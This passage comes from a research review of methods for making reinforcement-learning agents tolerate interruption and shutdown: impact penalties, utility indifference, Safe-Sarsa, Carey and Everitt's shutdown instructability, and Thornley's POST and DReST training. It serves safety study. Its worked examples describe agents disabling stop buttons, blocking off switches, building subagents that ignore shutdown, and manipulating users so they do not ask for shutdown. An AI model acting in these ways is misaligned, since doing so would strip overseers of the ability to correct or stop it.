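The theorem limits the penalty for reversible actions, but it does not guarantee a large penalty for irreversible ones, which the agent needs in order to avoid side effects. For example, if a random goal depends only on the left half of the grid, destroying green cells on the right could leave that goal's attainable value unchanged.

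Turner and colleagues suggest why this may not happen often. They hypothesize that, in this environment, the values of different goals rise and fall together, so an action that spoils many goals will usually spoil any particular one. For example, destroying a pattern in SafeLife may limit what the agent can do later in so many ways that almost any goal becomes harder to achieve.

Other results fit less well with the idea that the values of goals are closely linked. If they are, extra goals should do no harm, and in the small gridworlds more goals did reduce side effects, with one gridworld needing about five for good results. But in the much larger SafeLife, one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly, which the researchers could not explain. How they generated the goal also mattered. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the image's pixels, AUP still removed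 48% of side effects on the levels with spawners but achieved little on the other three tasks. The success of a single goal in SafeLife therefore may not carry over to other environments.

### A separate agent for safety

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, keep safety out of the reward. They train two agents. One learns only to minimise side effects. The other learns the task, and during training it pays a cost that grows with the difference between its own action probabilities and those of the safe agent:

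training loss = task loss + β × (distance between the two agents' action probabilities).

If the safe agent would almost never step left in some situation, the task agent receives a large penalty for doing so. Where the safe agent has no strong preference, the task agent can act almost freely.

The approach is attractive because the safe agent can be reused. Miret and colleagues trained one on a static level where the task was to remove patterns, then used it unchanged to guide agents that were building patterns on levels with spawners. These agents generally did about as well as those whose safe agent had trained alongside them. When the task was to remove patterns on changing levels, an ordinary side-effect penalty made the agent so cautious that it failed, while agents with a safe partner learned the task.

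But the safe agent learns from SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects, so someone must first define what counts as a side effect. AUP tries to make that definition unnecessary. Miret and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to AUP, and the two could be combined by training the safe agent on AUP's penalty. Their tests also favoured successful runs, because during training they kept whichever version of an agent finished the test levels fastest.

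### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

These experiments did not settle what problem an impact penalty is meant to solve. A designer can list the faults of each version, but can't tell when the list is complete without a definition of success. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said the original idea was an agent that didn't know the true human goal it would eventually pursue but could still serve it well.

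Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this into a special kind of assistance game. The agent begins with only a range of possible goals, and at some later moment the human reveals the true one. If there is a fixed probability p that this happens at each step, the agent's best policy until then is the one that maximises the discounted sum of

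(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s),

with (1 − p)γ as the discount factor. R̄(s) is the reward for being in state s, averaged over the possible goals. V̄(s) is the total the agent could earn from that state if it knew the goal, averaged in the same way.

Suppose a robot can make room in a workshop by scrapping a machine. Averaged over the possible goals, it earns 1.0 per step without the machine and 0.9 with it. Once it learns the true goal, it can expect to earn 15 in total without the machine and 20 with it. Let p be the chance that it learns the goal at each step. If p is 0.1, so that learning the goal takes ten steps on average, scrapping the machine gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 per step and keeping it gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.81, so the robot keeps it. If p is 0.01, scrapping gives 1.14 and keeping gives 1.09, so the robot scraps it. On this account, the right weight for an impact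 penalty depends on how soon the designers expect to correct the agent's goal.

To see whether AUP fits this definition, the researchers let agents act for ten steps in two of the old gridworlds, then switched them to the best policy for a newly revealed goal. In the crate gridworld, the AUP agent scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the gridworld with a person, it scored higher on only 49%, and the researchers don't know why. The AUP agent did much better than the ordinary agent when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite, so it had remained able to pursue either goal.

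The theory is still only loosely connected to the method. Turner and colleagues have not shown that AUP solves the game, only that the solution has a similar form, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". The game also assumes that the agent can't influence when the human reveals the goal. The researchers acknowledge that in reality, an agent acting to keep its options open might benefit from preventing people from correcting it. So although the theory gives an agent a reason to spare the crate, it doesn't show designers how to stop the agent from interfering with its off switch.

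### Language-model agents

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train language-model agents with an impact penalty. The closest method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), applies a penalty when an agent chooses among possible actions. The penalty is modelled on AUP but uses evaluations from weaker models instead of auxiliary goals.

Turner has doubts about how much the original problem still matters. In October 2024 he wrote on his website, turntrout, that when he began this work he had expected robots that learned everything by RL in simulated worlds, but AI had developed differently. A robot that runs on a language model would know that someone who asks for a clean room doesn't want broken vases. He thinks it is more likely to break one because it mispredicts what its arm will do. An impact penalty would be of limited help with that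 kind of accident, because the agent has to predict the damage for the penalty to affect its choice.

He concluded that the work on impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He could still imagine using AUP to train language-model agents to check with a person before doing something drastic, but he added that simply asking them to check might work just as well.

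## Utility indifference: making an agent neutral about interruption

An agent that keeps its options open may also stop people from switching it off. Armstrong's utility indifference addresses this directly by leaving the system's goal as it is and changing the reward the system receives when people intervene. Assistance games instead rely on the system's uncertainty about what people want.

### Compensation for being stopped

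Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general formula. An agent pursues a reward R until something changes its goal, such as somebody pressing a stop button, and then pursues a different reward R′. At the change it receives a single payment,

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most reward the agent could have expected from continuing to pursue R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects from pursuing R′ instead. The compensating reward is the first minus the second, so the agent neither gains nor loses by the change.

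Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for completing its round (all the numbers are invented). In half of all rounds an operator presses a stop button, and the robot must then park, which earns 3. The robot could block the button or press it itself, but either would take time and reduce its reward by 1.

| What the robot does | Earnings without compensation | Earnings with compensation of 10 − 3 = 7 |
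|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (3 + 7) = 10 |
| Blocks the button | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Presses the button itself | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 7 − 1 = 9 |

The payment also depends on how the round is going. If the robot has lost half its parcels by the time the operator presses the button, V*(R) is only 5 and the payment falls to 2, so the robot still has a reason to work well beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts as well as possible for R before the change and for R′ after it.

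In this example, any compensating reward between 5 and 9 makes leaving the button alone the robot's best choice. A smaller reward makes it worth blocking the button, and a larger one makes it worth pressing. But if blocking and pressing each subtract only 0.1 from the robot's total reward, the compensating reward has to lie between 6.8 and 7.2. The designers therefore need a good estimate of the robot's prospects in every situation where somebody might stop it.

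The same compensating reward can make an agent neutral about any change of goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Judging age by looks is right two times out of three, and people check one guest in a hundred. A robot that judges by looks gets a reward of about 0.50 per guest, while one that gives everyone a wristband gets 0.99 because it sells more drinks. If the robot receives the compensating reward when it moves from the door to the bar, it no longer gains anything from the extra wristbands and goes back to judging by looks. These figures come from calculation, not from a trained robot.

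Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the compensatory reward is not stable, because an agent would lose nothing by deleting it from its own program. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), so that the agent would lose a little by deleting it. In the delivery example, subtracting 99% of V(R′) would give the robot a total reward of 10.03 if somebody stops it and 10 if nobody does. This gives the robot a small incentive to get itself stopped, so the adjustment must stay smaller than the reward the robot would lose by going to the button.

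### Faults found on paper

Compensation removes the robot's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but also its incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the delivery robot uses its brake only after a stop order, and can increase its reward from 10 to 10.1 by stripping the brake for parts. If the operator then presses the button, compensation brings the robot's total reward to 10.1 as well, because that is what it would have received by carrying on. The robot therefore gains 0.1 by stripping the brake, whether or not anyone wants it to stop.

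*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Utility indifference falls short of this in several ways, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) summarises. An indifferent agent need not maintain equipment that it uses only during shutdown, or make sure that it receives the right instruction. It also has no reason to avoid building subagents (other programs or machines that work for it) that ignore shutdown orders. These faults all arise because, until the order arrives, the agent chooses its actions as if no order will ever come.

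Carey found another problem with a simple version of the scheme, using the game in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward. The robot's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it has reached the place where the person can use the switch. If avoiding that place slightly reduces the robot's reward, the robot doesn't avoid it, and the person does as well as with a robot hard-coded to obey. If avoiding it slightly increases the reward, the robot with the sign error does so, and the person can no longer achieve a net gain whatever they do.

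Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power. The robot gets the compensation only if it reaches the switch, so nothing offsets the gain from never reaching it. A designer could instead match the compensation to whatever the robot would get by avoiding shutdown, but the robot would then be exactly indifferent, and the theory would no longer determine what it does. Adding a rule that the robot defers to the person whenever two options tie doesn't help much, because it would have to defer in every decision that affects the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own.

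### Overriding the action instead of paying for it

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) turned indifference into a property of learning algorithms. The paper is concerned with robots that keep learning while people supervise them. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and somebody then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Half its trips outside therefore bring no reward, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

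"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, so that for a few steps the robot performs actions someone else chose. The robot gets no extra reward to compensate for the interruption. Whether it learns to avoid being interrupted depends on how its learning algorithm handles actions it didn't choose.

Two standard algorithms differ on exactly this point. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way, set by a learning rate α, towards the reward r it has just received plus the estimated value of the next state s′. Q-learning uses the best action available there:

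Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over all actions a′. Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns the value of what the agent actually does, including anything an operator makes it do.

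A robot in a short corridor illustrates the effect (the numbers are again invented, and there is no discounting). The robot starts at the entrance and can walk through to a goal worth 10. Half the time, an operator takes over midway and backs the robot out, which ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The robot could also detour to a panel and disable the operator's control, but the lost time makes that route worth 8.

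When the robot steps into the corridor, Q-learning updates its estimate for entering the corridor using the value of the best action from the middle, which is 10 for going on. It uses 10 even if the operator then makes the robot back out. The retreat changes only the estimate for backing out, which really is worth 0. Sarsa uses 10 when the robot goes on and 0 when it backs out, so its estimate for entering the corridor settles around 5.

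| Algorithm | Corridor | Detour to the panel | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Use the corridor |
| Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Disable the operator's control |
| Safe-Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Use the corridor |

Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe-Sarsa, changes only the action used in the update. It replaces the action the robot took with one drawn from the robot's own policy, which is what the robot would have done if nobody had interfered.

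### How often people may interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however people have interrupted it in the past, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa have this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In their counterexample, the best policy is worth 2 to an agent that nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to stay out of reach, which is worth 1.8.

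The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with bounded rewards. It requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of its moves made at random falls towards zero.

That last requirement limits interruptions, because an agent that people always override in some state can never try anything else there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent obey an interruption only with probability θ, which rises towards 1. One schedule that works sets the chance of a random move to 1/√n and θ to 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. After 100 visits, the agent explores 10% of the time and obeys 90% of interruptions, and after 10,000 visits it explores 1% of the time and obeys 99%. The chance that it explores and ignores an interruption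 is 1/n, and since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent never stops trying new actions.

This condition is awkward for an emergency stop, because θ is the chance that the button works once somebody has pressed it, not how often people press it. On the 100th visit to a dangerous spot, a press would have a one in ten chance of doing nothing. The theorem also covers only the agent's behavior in the limit and sets no bound on how badly it behaves along the way.

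Designers can avoid the problem by training the agent without interruptions and adding the override to the finished policy. The problem arises only for agents that keep learning while people supervise them.

Some writers had worried that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to avoid losing reward. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample by proving a similar result for an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. They leave open whether every algorithm can be made safe so easily, including those that adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of values, and whether θ can rise to 1 faster while keeping some guarantee about what the agent learns. They also leave open how to handle planned interruptions. An agent that will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should finish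 or pause its work first, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

### Two agents at an off switch

Leike and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks instead of tables. In their gridworld, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a narrow corridor. One cell of the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends at 100 steps, which greatly lowers its score. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption.

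Two kinds of agent trained for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow could do this only if the program recorded the action that was actually carried out. When the interruption takes over, the agent may propose to go left while the environment moves it up, into a wall. If the program records that the agent went left and got nowhere, the agent learns that going left fails half the time, which makes the button attractive. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the upward move instead. They had also turned off multi-step learning, a standard feature of Rainbow, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. An engineer using the standard version of Rainbow could easily have lost the agent's indifference to interruption without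 noticing.

The result is encouraging, but it covers one small map, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their training runs because A2C was unstable. Their score only approximates safe interruptibility, and they warn that using it as a training objective could introduce a bias.

Another of their gridworlds shows a drawback that off-policy learning can have. The agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. The whisky makes it move at random 90% of the time, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it estimates its later reward as if it could still walk straight to the coin. A version of Rainbow with the on-policy Sarsa update learns to leave the flask alone. An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides when it learns also ignores its own lapses, such as these random moves,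 which a designer may well want it to take into account.

### Several learners at once

Safe interruptibility can fail when agents learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam then becomes afraid to brake, even when there is snow on the road. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this.

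The problem provably disappears if every agent can see what all the others do and learns the value of combined actions. That is often impractical, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Agents that see only their own actions fail even in a game with a single state, where two players earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. When an operator overrides one player, the other's rewards change, and it can't tell why.

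The repair is to send every agent a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, and to discard those steps from the training data. Discarding data is risky in general, because if the discarded steps were always the ones that led to a particular place, the agents would learn that the place is unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in their model, where an interruption changes which actions the agents take but not what those actions lead to. They report no experiments, and their proofs cover agents that store values in tables, not neural networks.

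### An agent that never notices

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tried to hide the interruption from the agent. They had considered compensating the agent for lost reward but thought the right amount was too hard to calculate. In their scheme, pressing the button disconnects the agent from its body and connects it to a simulation of the same surroundings. The agent continues its task there and collects simulated reward while a person steers the real robot out of danger.

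Returning to the real world is the difficult part, because the robot is no longer where the agent left it. If the agent has to walk back to work, it loses reward and may learn that interruptions are bad. Riedl and Harrison make a copy of the agent that can't learn. The copy walks the real robot back to the place with the highest reward while the original continues in the simulation. The original regains control of the robot after the copy gets there.

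The scheme was tested in a gridworld where an agent earned 10 points for each step on a blue cell and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed the button, after which a person or program drove the agent away from the blue cell.

| Condition | Points the agent counted per trial | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
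| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with a copy walking back | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with the agent walking back | 9,758 | No |

The agent in the simulation counted as many points as an uninterrupted agent, although its body spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from the blue cell or on the way back. The copy made a difference when Riedl and Harrison moved the button and stopped penalizing steps off the blue cell. The agent that had to walk back by itself then disabled the button every time, while the full scheme still worked.

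The third row is surprising because this agent used Q-learning, which should ignore interruptions. A likely explanation is that the agent processed the remote control as an event in its environment instead of a substitution of its own actions, and the theorem covers only substitutions. Leike and colleagues encountered the same distinction when they had to correct the record of Rainbow's moves.

Hiding interruptions is easy in a gridworld, where a simulation can be a perfect copy. A real robot would need a simulation that it couldn't distinguish from a street or a hospital. The agent could learn to avoid the button if the task were harder in the simulation, or to seek it if the task were easier there. Riedl and Harrison also acknowledge that they can't give a guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

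### When indifference amounts to obedience

These experiments measured whether agents leave a button alone. Carey and Everitt set a stricter standard. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it shuts down whenever the person asks, ensures that the person is vigilant enough to ask whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, and is cautious, so that stopping it at any time would do the person no harm on balance. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

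They prove that utility indifference can produce a weak form of this, in which the agent is cautious and keeps the person vigilant, but obeys only the requests that can actually arise under its policy. The full form would also cover a request that the person never makes in practice. Even the weak form depends on four conditions:

- Any plan that is best on the assumption that no shutdown request will come must leave the person vigilant.
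- Any such plan must also leave the agent, and any subagents, able to shut down.
- Whatever the agent does, there must be some chance that the person asks for shutdown and some chance that they don't.
- Shutting down must never do harm, whatever the agent has done before.

The first two assume much of what indifference was supposed to provide. An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it has no particular reason to keep people well informed or to keep its off switch working. It may do so by luck, or because its designers have set up its environment to make this likely.

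Carey and Everitt give an example in which indifference fails to protect the user. A system can choose whether to manipulate its user, and half of all users would prefer it to shut down. Those users all ask for shutdown if they aren't manipulated, but some don't ask if they are. Manipulation also raises the system's ordinary reward, as flattery might for a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking. An indifferent system therefore manipulates the user and then follows the user's instructions. It isn't trying to prevent shutdown, but the user gets an average value of −¼, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

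Causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes some of the older faults. The agent plans both for a world in which the request comes and for one in which it doesn't, and treats the balance between them as something it can't affect. This gives it a reason to keep its brake and to avoid building subagents that won't stop. But the agent still manipulates the user in this example.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward with the three conditions as hard constraints. This works by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the person. They point out that a designer who knew this could build a system to pursue it directly and would need a shutdown button much less.

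### Later versions, and language models

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) addresses the problem that an indifferent agent doesn't protect its own safety equipment. Holtman adds a compensating layer to an agent that can reason about changes to its own goals, and studies the design with proofs and a simulator. The resulting agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, although a sufficiently hostile environment can still break it. The simulations illustrate how such agents behave in a toy universe, but don't involve training one.

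*The Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) comes closer to a training method. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent a change to its goal without losing any reward by doing so. That prediction determines its reward when it accepts the change, so, as in Armstrong's scheme, it loses nothing by accepting. Hudson also describes an extension to agents that the first one creates, which addresses the subagent problem. In two gridworld experiments, agents learned goals of this kind and behaved as intended. This is useful evidence that the reward can be learned, but the worlds are about as simple as those of 2017.

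No published work appears to have trained a language model with a compensation term. The existing guarantees would not carry over easily, because RL for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are among the algorithms that Orseau and Armstrong left open. Leike and colleagues class these methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though sometimes easy to modify.

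A developer might need an agent to be neutral about interruption when training it on long programming jobs that people sometimes stop halfway. If a stopped job scores zero, training favours whatever makes stopping less likely, such as hiding a risky step. The developer could drop stopped jobs from the data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. If people stop a reckless shortcut every time it goes wrong, the remaining data will contain only the times it worked.

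A compensation term would give each interrupted attempt the score it was on course to receive. The estimate of that score would have to reflect how the attempt was going up to the moment it was stopped. An obvious estimate is the average score of the model's other attempts at the same job, but it doesn't do this. If that average were 0.6, an attempt heading for failure would receive 0.6 if stopped and 0 otherwise, so the model would have an incentive to get itself stopped whenever it was doing badly.

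## Training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down

Compensating an agent for being stopped works reliably only if the compensation closely matches what the agent loses. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to train agents that needs no compensation. The agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both end in shutdown after the same number of steps. Otherwise it has no preference between them, however good or bad either one is. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

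He presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Both targets depend on complicated human judgements. For instance, an agent is resisting shutdown if it stays switched on by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work. By contrast, a trainer can measure the length of an episode just by counting steps.

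### Preferences with gaps

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two. If it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference between them.

Ordinary indifference is easily lost. If an agent gives every outcome a single score, and a short run and a long run both score 10, adding 0.1 to the long run makes the agent prefer it. Soares and colleagues, and later Thornley, proved that agents of roughly this kind will rarely be indifferent about when they shut down.

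Unlike indifference, a gap in an agent's preferences can survive a small improvement to one of the options. Thornley's example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. If the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, the person always chooses it over plain mint, but may still pick at random between it and pistachio. Giving each flavor a score can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint. Another change, such as adding raisins to the mint, might close the person's gap, but a POST agent's gap between different lengths is supposed to stay open whatever the options are. A POST agent that wants only paperclips always chooses nine paperclips in three steps over five in three steps, but it chooses at random between five in three steps and a million in four.

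Agents with such gaps in their preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free, so they might have a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to the plan is always rational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

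### From random choice to leaving the switch alone

Thornley's theory predicts that an agent that chooses at random between lengths will still consistently allow shutdown, rather than resist it half the time. The prediction covers choices that change how likely each length is but not which lengths are possible. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown in the real world is a choice of this kind. Agents there choose between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

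| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The agent has no preference between courses of events of different lengths | To be produced by training |
| It has no preference between two lotteries unless the same lengths are possible in both | Proved from the step above and three conditions on competent choice |
| Competent agents in use always choose between lotteries with the same possible lengths | Argued |
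| Competent agents won't pay to shift the odds between things they have no preference between | Argued |
| The agent won't pay to shift the odds between lengths | Proved from the steps above |
| It never resists shutdown when resisting is costly | Proved, if the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one |
| Resisting is almost always costly | Argued |

The theory's central condition is that the agent won't give up anything it values to change the odds of when it is shut down. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips and meets this condition would allow shutdown rather than spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

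| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that follows the no-payment rule compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each run length. Whether it runs for one step or two, it makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown. It ignores the fact that resisting makes a second step more likely, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is useless to people.

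The proofs guarantee their conclusions only if their starting conditions hold. One of the three conditions on competent choice is that an agent's preferences never run in a circle. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a POST agent preferred one lottery to another that shares only some of its lengths, there would be a series of lotteries in which it preferred each to the next and the last to the first.

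The no-payment rule is based on another ice-cream example. A customer who likes five flavours equally, and gets one by spinning a wheel, won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues also prove that an agent that did pay such bribes would be following a worse policy than another available to it, because it chooses at random when it has a free choice and could have shifted the odds there without paying.

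Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this too. Training would correct a coffee-fetching agent that bribed the barista to hand it one of two identical cups, because the bribe would waste its user's money. The example is a weaker guide to shutdown, because the user doesn't care which cup arrives but often does care whether an agent finishes its work. Training on ordinary tasks could reward an agent for using a few resources to avoid an interruption, even if other training had made it choose lengths at random.

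### When resisting costs nothing

Thornley thinks resisting shutdown almost always requires the agent to give something up, usually time, energy or computing power that it could have spent on its goal. One of his exceptions is a paperclip-making agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent gives up nothing by blocking the button, so the rule against giving something up to resist shutdown doesn't apply. The remedy is to have several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

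In another case, surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent might expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step if it resists and survives, but only 2 if it allows shutdown and survives anyway. Resisting is then better if the agent reaches the second step and allowing is better if it doesn't, so the rule doesn't determine which it should choose. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little into resisting, and in his example its chance of reaching the second step rises only from 10% to 10.01%.

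The problem is harder when the agent can plan ahead. Before it learns whether its prospects are good, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if they are. A larger share of the long runs will then be profitable. In Thornley's example, the agent's average earnings in long runs rise from 2.5 to 3.33, while its earnings in short runs stay at 2. The rule now favours building the robot, although the agent would not resist shutdown itself once it knew its prospects. Thornley expects this to be rare because the agent must be able to commit itself in advance, and doing so uses resources. No proof covers this prediction, which depends on how much of their resources future agents would have to use.

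POST also does not forbid an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown, a problem it shares with utility indifference. Thornley points out that the easiest agent to build is an exact copy, which would have the same preferences. An agent that wanted a helper with different preferences would probably have to train one, and people could watch for that training.

### A reward that pays for variety

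Ordinary RL problems always have a best policy that involves no randomness, so they give an agent no reason to vary its choices. Thornley and colleagues therefore have the agent play the same gridworld many times, without letting it see or remember which lengths it chose before. They use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks when the agent repeats a length. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

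λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in the current round, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. m is the most the agent could have collected at the chosen length, so a perfect short round and a perfect long round earn the same reward before the adjustment for repetition.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, (i − 1)/k is 1 in the third round. If the agent chose the long run in both earlier rounds, N is 2 for another long run, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9. N is 0 for a short run, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. If the agent has chosen each length once, the factor is 1 for either length.

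An agent with memory could alternate between short and long runs. An agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time. Over two perfect rounds, an agent that always picks the long run earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949. One that picks it 80% of the time earns 1.982 on average, and one that picks it half the time earns 2.001. These small differences grow in longer series. In the 32nd round, an agent that has never varied its choice earns less than a fifth of the normal reward.

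Two scores measure the result. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

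Σ p(l) × (average collected at length l) / (most that any policy could collect at length l).

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected DReST reward, over a series of more than one round, also has the highest possible score on both measures. The factor for repetition is always positive, so collecting more coins at the chosen length always increases the reward. The factor falls with each repeat, and the agent can't tell the rounds apart, so its expected reward is highest when it chooses every length with equal probability. The theorem covers only optimal policies and doesn't address whether they resist shutdown.

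### One gridworld, then many

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on agents that stored their policies in tables and trained separately in each gridworld. In their main example, a round lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best available coin either way. DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.199 and 0.936.

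The formula includes m, which would be hard to calculate for a complicated job, but the designers don't need to know it exactly. When Thornley and colleagues left m out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin at one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin at the other. This tolerance is a practical advantage over compensation, which has to be accurate whenever avoiding shutdown is easy. DReST also works with policy-gradient methods, which Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees don't cover.

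In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to levels an agent has never seen. They trained neural networks with PPO and A2C for 100 million steps. The 976 training levels were 34 basic designs and their rotated, reflected and shifted versions, and the test levels used different designs. The table gives averages over five runs.

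| Agent | Usefulness on training levels | Usefulness on new levels | Neutrality on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On new levels, DReST agents were therefore about three quarters of the way to full neutrality. In a level with two lengths, a score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of them about 79% of the time. Because the score is an average, the agents may have split their choices evenly on some levels and hardly varied them on others. In theory this matters little, since the argument for the no-payment rule needs only some randomness, not an even split. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues gave usefulness a weight of 0.7 and neutrality 0.3 when choosing their training settings.

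DReST agents were more useful than ordinary agents on new levels, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C (the rounded scores in the table give 17%). They had not expected this, and suggest that random choice discourages an agent from memorising its training levels. The PPO results fit this well, because the ordinary agent was better on its training levels and worse on new ones. But with A2C, the DReST agent was slightly ahead even on the training levels. Another possible reason is that usefulness is measured relative to the chosen length. If short rounds are easier to play perfectly, an agent that chooses them more often will score higher without being better at long ones.

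The PPO agent did much better on new levels when it trained on more varied ones. After 20 million steps on just the 34 basic designs, it scored 0.510 for usefulness and 0.524 for neutrality on new levels. With all 976 training levels, it scored 0.739 and 0.805. Neutrality learned in a narrow range of situations may therefore not extend far beyond them.

### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

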